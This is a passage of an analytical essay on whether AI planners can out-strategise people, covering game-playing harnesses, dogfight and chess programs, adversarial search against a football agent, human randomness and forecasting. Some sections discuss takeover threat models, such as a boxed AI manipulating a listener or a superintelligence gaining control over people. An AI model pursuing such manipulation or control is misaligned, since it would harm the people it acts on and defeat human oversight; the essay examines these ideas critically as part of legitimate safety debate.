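The last step addresses a common failure of the terminal agents, which often detected a problem but carried on. In level 2 of ls20, an agent without this check treated the refuelling stations as reusable. After its first wrong prediction, when Schema would have cancelled the plan, it made 42 more moves, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

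With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 percent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, compared with 58.7 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. Claude Code also let the model keep notes and run code, so tools alone don't explain the gain. Fable won all 25 games with Schema and 14 in Claude Code. With Schema, it finished every game in fewer actions than the human baseline and used 57 percent as many actions overall. The older Opus 4.8's score rose from 45.4 to 86.1 percent.

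Zeng and colleagues also removed one part of Schema at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score on the ten games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Description of the rules in prose | 58.8% |
| No check during a plan | 52.4% |

The program helped most where the model had to track many constraints at once. In one level, the player has to connect pieces without letting them overlap while one of them grows. The version that described the rules in prose repeatedly rechecked how the pieces connect and needed 1,219 actions, while the complete version listed the possible arrangements and needed 279.

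These results come from public games, which ARC Prize does not use for official scores because developers can tune their systems to them. Comparing the same model with and without Schema on the same games is still informative, though the researchers may have designed Schema with some of those games in mind. Schema also helped on DiG-bench, where Astra's wins on the 21 public games rose from 19 to 21 at maximum effort and from 11 to 19 at medium effort.

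Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that ability. That fits Fable and Opus 4.8 well. Astra needed less help, reaching 99.9 percent on the harder private games with only a good memory. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented its own shorthand for the objects, rules and plans in each game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a map reader, a planner and a checker for its own predictions, much as it would have under Schema. ARC Prize also reports that a small model that plays by writing Python won the first prize for open systems in ARC-AGI-3's 2026 competition. The foundation had predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as happened earlier with written reasoning.

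### Games that never run out

ARC-AGI-3 went from almost entirely unsolved to nearly solved in under six months. Ying, Collins and colleagues had anticipated the general problem in their 2025 paper, *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. A game tests how well a system learns only while the game is new. Once developers can practise on it or on similar games, a high score may reflect what the system learned beforehand, so any fixed set of games eventually stops being a reliable test of learning.

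One proposal is to test AI systems on suites of games that designers keep renewing, changing the underlying structure and not just the appearance. Mystery Blocksworld would not qualify because it is an old planning puzzle with the names disguised. Systems would be judged by how quickly they learn how each new game works by exploring it. ARC-AGI-3 already partly follows this plan, and keeping some of its games secret helps them stay unfamiliar for longer. But producing new games takes a studio of designers and regular sessions with human testers, and the ARC Prize Foundation found that coming up with ideas was often the hardest part. If models learn a type of game faster than people can invent new types, the tests will keep falling behind.

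### Games without an opponent

Nearly all of these tests have new rules but no opponent. A few of the games contain something that looks like an enemy. One of them, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. When Astra could run code, it wrote one program to handle combat and another to predict the patrols. Predicting the patrols works because they follow fixed rules. ARC Prize lists deterministic mechanics among the test's limitations, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

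This makes exploration much safer than it would be against an adversary. A system can try an action and rely on the result for the rest of the game. An opponent who knew how Schema works could behave predictably until the model had written a program that matched every past move, then change tactics when a wrong prediction would do the most damage. Schema would detect the change at once, but perhaps too late to recover.

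Learning rules is also a different skill from finding flaws in one's own judgement. KataGo had the rules of Go from the start and still lost to amateurs who built a ring of stones. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not reveal a weakness like that, because no one in the benchmark's games is looking for it.

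## Can machines devise strategies that people do not expect?

In games with an opponent, unlike those of ARC-AGI-3, machines have devised strategies that people did not expect. AlphaGo's move 37 astonished professionals, and a program discovered the ring attack on KataGo after people had missed it for three years. These examples count against the case for human originality, which assumes that people invent strategies and machines only repeat them. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) collects others. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet twenty times the pot, and it divided its bets among so many sizes that one of the professionals it beat said no human could do the same. After playing AlphaStar, the StarCraft II professional Dario Wünsch said it had used strategies he had never thought of.

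The same kind of program can also be rigid. Scharre describes a Dota 2 match in which the audience picked a poor set of characters for OpenAI Five. The program kept using its usual tactics, which didn't suit those characters, and played badly. The tactics it had worked out in training could surprise people, but it didn't invent new ones when its circumstances changed.

### Head-on attacks in a simulated dogfight

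In August 2020, DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated close-range fights between two fighter aircraft. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who organised the event at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Programs from eight teams fought each other, and the winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an F-16 instructor pilot with the call sign Banger.

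Heron's program, Falco, won mainly by attacking head-on. It turned towards its opponent at the start and aimed its gun as the two aircraft flew at each other. Human pilots learn to avoid this because the aircraft could collide. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, US training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. Falco learned the tactic, which nobody had programmed, over about five weeks of simulated fights against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft.

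Falco beat Banger 5–0. Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but DeMay and colleagues describe a match of only five fights, and DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) also reports 5–0. The Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that Banger never got in a shot.

Surprise probably had little to do with the result. Banger had watched Falco's earlier fights, so he knew about the head-on attacks beforehand, and by the last fight he had faced them four times. He lost mostly because Falco aimed so well. In the simulator, an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide. Heron's lead developer attributed Falco's accuracy to smooth control, saying it made about ten adjustments per second while its rivals seemed to make fifty.

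Banger was the one who tried something new. Verdict reports that after four defeats he said the standard things pilots do were not working and that he would "do something different". In the fifth fight he manoeuvred hard to avoid the first head-on passes, then took the fight down towards the minimum altitude. This was sensible because Heron's agents had broken the altitude limit in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. But Heron had corrected that fault through training before the final. Banger survived longer than before but still lost, even though he could learn between fights and Falco could not.

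The conditions favoured Falco in other ways. It received the exact position and motion of both aircraft, which no real sensor provides. Banger's headset displayed much of the same information, but he had to read it while flying. He also said that his training made him reluctant to fly so close to another aircraft or take such a shot, and that Falco could exploit this. Falco's tactics were therefore original partly because they broke a restriction that pilots had adopted for good reasons. However, the simulator favoured Banger in one way, because he did not have to endure the strong forces of real turns.

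Later tests used real aircraft. Chinese military researchers claimed that their program won a dogfight in which it flew one small drone and a person on the ground flew the other, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*.

### Training a team of different players

A program that settles on one good way to play may miss ideas that a different player would find. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a team of ten AI chess players with different styles could do better than a single AlphaZero. The ten players share one network, which receives a label identifying the player choosing the move and gives different move probabilities and value estimates depending on the label.

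To make the players differ, the researchers recorded where each player's pieces stood on average over its games. They then found each player's nearest teammate, the one with the most similar averages, and gave the player an extra reward for reaching boards typical of the ways in which the two differ. For example, if a player puts a bishop on g2 more often than its nearest teammate does, boards with a bishop there earn it something. The size and direction of this reward depend on the factor

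1 − (d / L)³

where d is the distance between the two players' averages and L is the distance the researchers want. At half that distance the factor is 0.875, which pushes the players apart. It is zero when d equals L, so the players can then concentrate on winning. At one and a half times L it is about −2.4, which pulls them back together and discourages them from being different at the cost of playing badly. One member of the team, player 0, receives no extra reward and learns only to win.

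The players castled at different times, built different pawn structures and preferred different openings. In 3,233 opening positions, the ten players together chose an average of 2.45 different moves when each searched 400 positions. But in the eight popular openings that the researchers examined closely, grandmasters had already played every move the players chose.

The variety mattered more on puzzles that people had collected or composed to challenge chess engines. The table shows the percentage solved when AlphaZero and each team member searched 100 million positions per puzzle and Stockfish 15 had 20 minutes per move.

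| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team's choice | At least one player | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (15 puzzles) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Penrose (53) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |

The team's choice is one player's answer, picked by a rule that compares the players' searches without seeing the solution. The next column counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solved it. No real program could always pick a player that solved the puzzle without knowing the answer. The gap between these columns shows that often a player found the solution but the rule picked a different answer.

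On the Challenge and Penrose sets, choosing among the team's players worked no better than using player 0 alone, so the improvement over AlphaZero came either from training alongside different teammates or from luck, since the researchers trained each system only once at this size. On Hard Talkchess, choosing among the players added nine points. The team also used about ten times as much search as AlphaZero, because each player searched separately. But extra attempts alone don't explain the benefit, because in a smaller version of the experiment on the Lichess puzzles, a team of five different players did better than the best player with repeated attempts.

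Stockfish 15, a single engine, did better than the team's choice on all four sets. Diversity helped AlphaZero with its blind spots, but building a stronger engine helped more. (The Lichess comparison is not quite fair, because Stockfish had checked those solutions.)

Zahavy and colleagues also investigated why the puzzles were hard for AlphaZero, using a version with less training. When they let it start half of its practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, its success on the Challenge set rose from 12 to 76 percent. They got a more precise answer from the Penrose set, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, who composed a drawn position in which one side has far more pieces but cannot use them. A person can see that the position is a draw by noticing that nothing can get through, but AlphaZero has to evaluate such positions correctly.

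After practising on a random 36 of the 53 positions, AlphaZero solved 15 of the other 17. In another test, the researchers held back one Penrose position and all its variations, and AlphaZero solved only 2 of 17. It could usually solve a new version of an idea it had practised, but it rarely solved positions based on an idea it hadn't. This is some of the clearest evidence that a planner depends on its training. Yet some members of the diverse team solved Penrose positions without this practice, presumably because each had seen a different range of games.

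The team was also stronger than AlphaZero in ordinary games. Player 0 led by about 30 Elo points, and choosing the best player for each opening raised the lead to 50. That choice relied on how each player had done against AlphaZero in hundreds of other games from the same opening, so it is more like picking a specialist than coming up with an original idea.

### Searching for situations that a strong team misplays

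Machines can also search directly for an opponent's mistakes. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) describe a method for this, MADRID, in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, and Samvelyan's thesis also covers it. They applied MADRID to TiZero, a team of agents that had trained for 45 days to play a football video game and had beaten earlier systems by a wide margin.

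MADRID needs other teams to compare with TiZero. The researchers used 48 versions saved during TiZero's own training and three simple programs that come with the game. They also divided the pitch into 160 areas. For each combination of comparison team and area, MADRID keeps the most damaging situation it has found with the ball in that area. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored situation and shifts the ball and players slightly at random.
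2. It lets the comparison team play TiZero from there, and lets TiZero play itself from the same start. Each game is short and ends at the first goal.
3. It calculates TiZero's *regret*, which is the comparison team's average result minus TiZero's, with 1 for a goal scored, 0 for no goal and −1 for a goal conceded.
4. If the regret is higher than that of the situation stored for the new area, the new situation replaces it.

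If the comparison team scores every time, while neither side scores when TiZero plays itself, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. TiZero has missed a chance that another team would have taken. If TiZero instead concedes every time against itself, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2, the maximum.

From random starts, TiZero was slightly better on average than the comparison teams. But in about 90 percent of MADRID's final situations, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when a better position was available, and sometimes scored own goals.

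An opponent can't simply place 20 players where it wants them, so many of these situations would be hard to bring about in a real match. Luck also inflates some of the results, because MADRID estimates regret from only four repetitions and keeps the highest values. But one weakness would be easier to exploit. TiZero's players always sprint and try to block opponents instead of taking the ball from them, so an opponent who moves slowly with the ball can walk past several defenders and score. Random changes and selection revealed this simple strategy, which a person could learn.

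### Can this kind of creativity be measured?

A test of adversarial creativity would have to show both that a strategy is new and that it beats a capable opponent. Existing benchmarks mostly measure one or the other.

Kaggle Game Arena, which Google DeepMind and the data science site Kaggle launched in August 2025, rates language models by their results in games against each other. In the opening chess tournament, OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. By February 2026, the organisers had added poker and Werewolf, a game of deception, and Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ratings, though stronger models now exist. The ratings don't reward originality, so a model that wins by playing well-known openings and waiting for its opponent to blunder earns the same points as one that wins with an idea nobody has seen.

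NoveltyBench (2025) measures how varied a model's answers are. A model answers the same request ten times, such as a request for a short story, and the benchmark counts how many answers differ meaningfully. A second score also accounts for their quality. The researchers found that 20 leading models of the time produced much less variety than human writers, and that larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. An opponent could exploit a model that keeps returning to the same idea. But the test has no opponent, and ten different commonplace answers count as varied, so a high score would not show that a model can devise a winning strategy.

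Work on chess puzzles comes closer to combining the two. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), a Google DeepMind team trained a network to compose positions and rewarded it for puzzles with a single, counter-intuitive solution, meaning roughly one that looks bad until an engine searches deeply. The rewards raised the share of generated puzzles that counted as counter-intuitive from 0.22 to 2.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent in an existing collection. Human experts rated a selection of the puzzles as more creative than those in puzzle books. But the network can arrange the whole board to make a surprising move work, while a player has to find such a move in a position that the opponent is trying to spoil.

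Unsolved mathematical problems provide a stricter test of novelty because there is no existing solution to copy. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ran its FrontierMath Erdős test, which gave models a fixed budget to work on 68 of the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

If the two solutions really were new, they are enough to refute the idea that a trained model can only repeat known answers. Their novelty needs careful checking, because in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems when it had only found published solutions. The 66 failures are harder to interpret, because human mathematicians had not solved those problems either, and no group of people has attempted the set on a similar budget. The test measures whether a model can find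 something new and correct, but it does not include an opponent, whose resistance might make doing so harder or less useful.

### Are these surprises just brute force?

People who believe that only humans can be original can object that the machines only searched exhaustively within rules that people had fixed. DARPA's Tim Grayson made a related point after the dogfights, telling Aviation Week that dogfighting was "a closed-world problem" that an algorithm could learn well, but that machines were still a long way from making intuitive decisions or managing a whole battle.

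None of these searches was exhaustive. AlphaZero failed to solve many puzzles even after examining 100 million positions, and MADRID tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of players. Falco did not search during a fight. Heron's lead developer explained that Falco chose its controls directly from the current situation, without predicting where either aircraft would go. It had found its tactics earlier, through at least four billion training examples.

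The objection still holds in a weaker form. The machines relied on enormous amounts of trial and error, and people supplied the rules, the possible actions and the measure of success. Falco could find a better way to use a gun but not a reason to avoid the fight. Scharre notes that such systems also often end up with a mediocre strategy because it is easier to find than a better one. They also need a simulator in which failure has almost no consequences.

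But knowing that trial and error produced a new strategy does not help the opponent who loses to it. Human players also work within fixed rules, and people still admire Lee Sedol's move 78 even though it was one of the legal moves. Chess players already use computers to find surprising moves. Zahavy and colleagues recount a game from the 2004 world championship match in which Vladimir Kramnik followed a prepared line that his engine had evaluated as winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, had run his own engine for longer, and it had found a decisive attack for Leko. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen has said that players now prepare by looking for ideas that engines miss, or miss in a short search, to use against other people.

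This reply works only if the contest follows the rules the machine trained under. The AlphaDogfight simulator had guns but no missiles, so an opponent who fired a missile from long range would have done something that appeared in none of Falco's billions of training examples.

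## Does unpredictability protect people from an AI planner?

People who can't outplay a machine may still hope to be too unpredictable for it to plan against. This hope often combines three different ideas. People can act randomly, choosing among their options by chance. They can act originally, choosing a move for good reasons that the other side has overlooked. Or the world may be so unpredictable that neither people nor machines can plan far ahead.

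Original moves and random moves can both be hard to predict, but they lead to different results. An amateur can't predict the moves of a world chess champion, or of an opponent who picks at random from reasonable-looking moves, but should expect to lose to the champion and has a fair chance against the other opponent. Lee Sedol's move 78 worked because AlphaGo evaluated the resulting position incorrectly, and a random move would hardly ever lead to such an error. Randomness offers narrower protection, which is easy to calculate in a game of hide-and-seek.

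### Hide-and-seek

Suppose someone hides in one of ten equally good places, and a searcher has time to look in only one. If the hider chooses at random, with equal odds for each place, the searcher will find her 10 percent of the time, however clever he is and even if he knows how she chooses. No other way of choosing can guarantee her better odds, because a searcher who also picks at random will find any hider 10 percent of the time. Choosing this way is therefore an equilibrium strategy, with the guarantee that the minimax theorem provides.

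Now suppose she hides in a favourite place 70 percent of the time and spreads her other choices evenly over the remaining nine. A searcher who knows this will look in the favourite place first.

| Places searched | Chance of finding an evenly random hider | Chance of finding a hider with a favourite place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 20% | 73% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Hiding at random removes the searcher's gain from predicting the hider, which is a 60-percentage-point higher chance of finding her when there is time for one search. It doesn't remove an advantage in resources. With five searches, the searcher finds a random hider half the time. With ten searches, or a camera in every hiding place, the searcher finds her whether or not she hides at random.

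Randomizing also has a drawback when some options are better than others. Suppose a courier can take a one-hour route or a three-hour route, and a robber waits on one of them. Being robbed is as bad for her as losing ten hours of work. If she always takes the short route and the robber knows it, she loses the equivalent of 11 hours per trip. If she tosses a coin, she travels for two hours on average and meets the robber half the time, so she loses the equivalent of seven hours per trip on average wherever he waits, which is the best she can guarantee. But if there is no robber, tossing a coin makes her average trip an hour longer than always taking the short route.

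Randomness helps even less in chess and Go. The opponent sees each move before answering it, so a perfect player would not need chance. Players can spoil an opponent's preparation by choosing randomly among equally good openings, without weakening their own position. But a player who chooses randomly among all the legal moves loses quickly, because most of them are bad.

### How random can people be?

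People are poor at randomising in their heads. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) traces this finding through more than a century of experiments. When people try to imitate a coin, they switch between heads and tails too often, avoid long runs, and keep the totals too even. A run of at least four heads or four tails occurs in about 77 percent of sequences of 20 fair tosses, but most people think it looks like a mistake.

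The 2024 review *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* lists ten such effects. One cause is that people remember what they have just chosen and avoid repeating it. Anything that interferes with this memory can make their sequences more random, as hypnosis did for some people.

The habit also affects decisions that matter. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) cites research in which professional decision-makers were reluctant to choose the same option several times in a row, even when it was correct each time.

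A simple program can exploit these habits by counting what the person has done after each short pattern, such as two heads followed by a tail, and betting on the most frequent continuation. *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) reports that programs could predict people's supposedly random choices between two options about 64 percent of the time on average. At that rate, a person who loses a dollar for every correct prediction and wins a dollar for every wrong one would lose an average of 28 cents a round. Telling people how they were doing against the predictions made no measurable difference.

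A handful of the people were so random that no program did better than a coin toss against them. Anyone else who knows they are predictable could easily do as well by tossing a coin and following the result.

A program that exploits people's habits also becomes predictable. Someone who knows how it works can build up a pattern while little is at stake and break it when the stakes are high. The program can protect itself by randomising too, but then it loses the advantage of prediction. Language models may also struggle to randomise. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* cites studies in which they favoured particular digits and didn't play rock, paper and scissors equally often, even though they could state that an equal mix was correct.

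### Do machines need to predict people?

Most choices aren't attempts to be random, and people who are trying to play well are easier to predict. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes Maia, a family of chess networks trained to predict the moves of ordinary players on Lichess. Each network trained on games from one range of ratings, between 1100 and 1900, and predicts without searching ahead, because search made its predictions less like human moves. Maia's first choice matched the human move 46 to just over 52 percent of the time, depending on the network and the players. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so this is far better than guessing.

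The predictions get worse away from the training data. Each Maia network was best near the skill level it had trained on, and *Maia-2* (2024) reports that accuracy falls substantially outside that level. Maia-2 uses a single network that considers both players' ratings, and it predicts better across most of the rating range. A later paper, *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025), claims a 25 percent improvement over Maia.

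In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) adapted a language model to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, using more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. The model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than existing psychological models did. It also predicted choices well in experiments with a new cover story, a changed structure or an entirely new subject.

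That counts against the idea that such models fail whenever the task is unfamiliar. But beating other models doesn't mean that Centaur can usually predict what a particular person will do next. Psychology experiments also tend to offer a few clearly defined options, such as two slot machines. Predicting how someone will negotiate is a different problem, because nobody has listed the options.

A strong planner may not need to predict what people will do. In the Maia experiments, no version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46 percent of human moves at any level of skill, yet these engines would beat the same players in practically every game. An engine looks for moves that hold up against the best replies it can find. Any other reply is usually worse for the player and leaves the engine in a better position than it calculated.

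Prediction matters more to a planner trying to exploit one particular opponent. The adversary that beat KataGo, for example, relied on predicting KataGo's replies. Being hard to predict therefore gives a person some protection against that kind of planner.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess at odds, in which the stronger side starts without one or more pieces, shows how large an advantage in resources people need to beat a stronger opponent, and which side benefits from a confusing position.

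Ordinary chess engines are bad at giving odds, which means starting a game without one of their pieces. They calculate as if the opponent will play as well as they do, so they rate every move as losing and have little basis for choosing the one that a person would find hardest to answer. In 2020 the engine Komodo played six games against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without one of its knights, and lost the match 5–1.

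Leela's developers added a setting that makes it plan for a weaker opponent, and later trained special networks for odds games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that finding the best move matters much less in these games than creating and maintaining tension. Leela often has to worsen its position further to get any chance of winning, for instance by sacrificing a couple of pawns when it is already missing a knight.

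The change worked. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial match in which Leela played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per side plus ten seconds per move. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, lost a blitz match 14–2 with an extra knight. With an extra rook he lost 9½–4½, although he had expected the bigger handicap to help him more than it did (Leela's hardware had been upgraded between the matches). He drew a match only when he had an extra queen, and those games were even faster.

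Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) shows how people lose such games. Lichess scores each player's accuracy out of 100, based on how much their moves reduced their chances of winning. Nobody given an extra rook beat Leela with a score below 97, and some people lost with scores of 90 to 92. Leela kept the position chaotic and slowly reduced its disadvantage until the human made one serious mistake. It then usually won through several smaller mistakes by the human.

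So confusion helps the machine in these games. A person with an extra rook wants a simple position where the rook decides the game, but wild play creates the complications Leela needs.

Time helps the person for the same reason. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* notes that extra time benefits the weaker player much more than the side giving the odds. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a slow match with an extra knight, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes it as close. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered titled players a prize for beating Leela in a much faster game, in which Leela started without its two knights and each side had three minutes for all its moves. The organiser thought it would probably take one of the very best grandmasters to win the prize.

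A winning strategy doesn't have to be original either. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* is one player's account of a win with a gambit line about 250 years old. The player explains that Leela does well at knight odds when the position stays closed, but doesn't avoid well-known openings that lead to open positions. People playing against the programs of the 1990s had looked for closed positions. The player needed to know which positions suit Leela, and an old opening was enough to avoid them.

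### What chaos puts out of reach

Even if people can't act unpredictably enough to protect themselves from an AI planner, the unpredictability of the world might protect them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that some predictions are impossible however intelligent the predictor is. They rely mainly on chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

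Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches some limit. If the first measurement is off by a thousandth of that limit, the forecast lasts about ten days. Each thousandfold improvement in the measurement's precision adds about ten more days. These improvements can't continue forever, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can measure.

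Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson write that simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the place and season. Those averages are still useful. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next January, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. Chaos usually leaves such statistics intact, although in some systems they also change unpredictably.

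Heninger and Johnson think unpredictability may partly protect people from an AI planner. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably impossible to predict, because single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. That would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. But they note that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies or dampens tiny uncertainties.

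AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes the kind of story this argument counts against. An AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that no human could predict. If uncertainty grows with each event, the AI can't predict the chain either.

Chaos protects a person against control that depends on predicting their exact reactions, but much less against methods that only have to work often enough. A shop that cuts its prices can't predict which customers will come, but more of them will, and it may not matter how chaotic their brains are. Similarly, fraudsters who send a million messages don't need to know who will reply.

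A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that if chaos in the brain has no predictable useful consequences, it can't do anything for people that a random number generator couldn't do for a machine. The commenter accepts that chaos would prevent anyone from forecasting a person's exact thoughts days ahead, but thinks it would be crazy to expect that anyway.

### Does intelligence matter less over longer periods?

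Barak and Edelman applied similar reasoning to strategy in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, such as engineering and software. But they argue that outcomes become more uncertain the further ahead anyone looks, until the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb and extra intelligence gives no advantage. Long-term strategy also involves many people who react to one another, which makes the uncertainty grow faster.

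Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. In one, a human chief executive works with AI engineers and advisers, and in the other AI does everything, including setting the strategy. They expect the second company to have little advantage, if any. This seems the right comparison for people who worry that an AI will outplan them, since they will often have AI help too.

Their evidence includes the results of Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if better information processing led to better long-term decisions, companies would hire leaders with the very highest scores.

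The data give this argument only limited support. Doctors have to pass exams that select for this kind of ability. Among company heads, scores also rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 standard deviations at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest. We can infer little from differences between Swedish men about a system that can process far more information than any of them.

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a plan yields a reward only at the end, and each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end. Then 37 percent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. A system that plans over years would rarely have a success to learn from. A company also can't rerun a decade the way a chess program can replay a position. This is a real obstacle, though a developer can reduce it by rewarding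 progress along the way. Barak and Edelman's remark that trial-and-error training had achieved little outside games is out of date, since recent reasoning models depend on it.

A reader's comment below the essay points to a different gap in its argument. To show that elaborate long-term plans never give an AI a decisive advantage, the essay would have to rule out every such plan, while the AI needs only one that works.

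### Foreseeing the result without the moves

The best-known reply to arguments of this kind is *Belief in Intelligence*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. He imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict any of Kasparov's moves, but he can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Likewise, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport may not know which turns he will take, but she knows where they will end up. In both cases the prediction depends on knowing what someone wants and how good they are at getting it.

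The planner doesn't have to foresee everything either. If the friend finds a road closed, he takes another one. In the example of the doubling error, a forecast that is never corrected is a thousand times further off after ten days. A planner that measures again every morning and corrects its course has to cope with at most one day's growth. Another comment in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a capable system asked to solve a problem would come up with plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

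Luck protects the weaker side less over many rounds. A player with a 52 percent chance of winning each round has about a 90 percent chance of winning most of 1,001 rounds. Neither Libratus nor its four opponents could predict the cards, but Libratus was clearly ahead after 120,000 hands.

How well these replies work depends on the situation. Replanning requires that the planner notices a problem in time, can correct it, and survives the first mistake. A planner can't change the weather, for example, however often it replans. A small advantage also can't accumulate when a decision comes up only once and can't be undone, such as whether to merge two companies. Chess has none of these difficulties, so Kasparov's example is easier than most of the cases Barak and Edelman have in mind. The airport example is closer to those cases, but the friend has a map and nobody is trying to stop him.

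Unpredictability limits both sides. If nobody can predict events more than a month ahead, an AI planner loses the advantage it would have had beyond that month, but people don't gain one, and they still have to compete with it within the month.

### What the record of AI forecasters shows

AI systems now compete with people at predicting world events, mainly with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that the accuracy of several AI systems is no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites.

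The institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to extrapolate. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, adds that the people who made those 2024 forecasts mostly worked alone and hardly updated their predictions, although teams that discuss and update do better. It also suggests that the models may be copying market prices, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

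*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 reliably beat those prices, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Copying the prices may therefore explain much of the machines' accuracy on these questions, but the superforecasters didn't clearly beat the market either.

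Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten of the site's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The people led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September. The Cup is open to anyone, and the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

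This record fits both sides of the argument about long-range prediction. The bots have caught up very quickly. If they now stop improving near the level of the best people, that would suggest that both are close to the limit of what anyone can know about such questions, but if they keep improving, the limit is further away. There is some reason to expect room for improvement, because skill has let people predict further ahead before. A 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

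In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company explains why he changed his mind about AI systems. He still finds their judgment generally worse than a person's, but they can do a week's research in half an hour, so they rely less on judgment. One read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Their advantage comes from resources, like extra searches in the hiding game, and being unpredictable doesn't reduce it.

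Besides forecasting what will happen, a planner has to predict what would happen if it acted in one way rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary forecasting questions, and that experts still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with an election.

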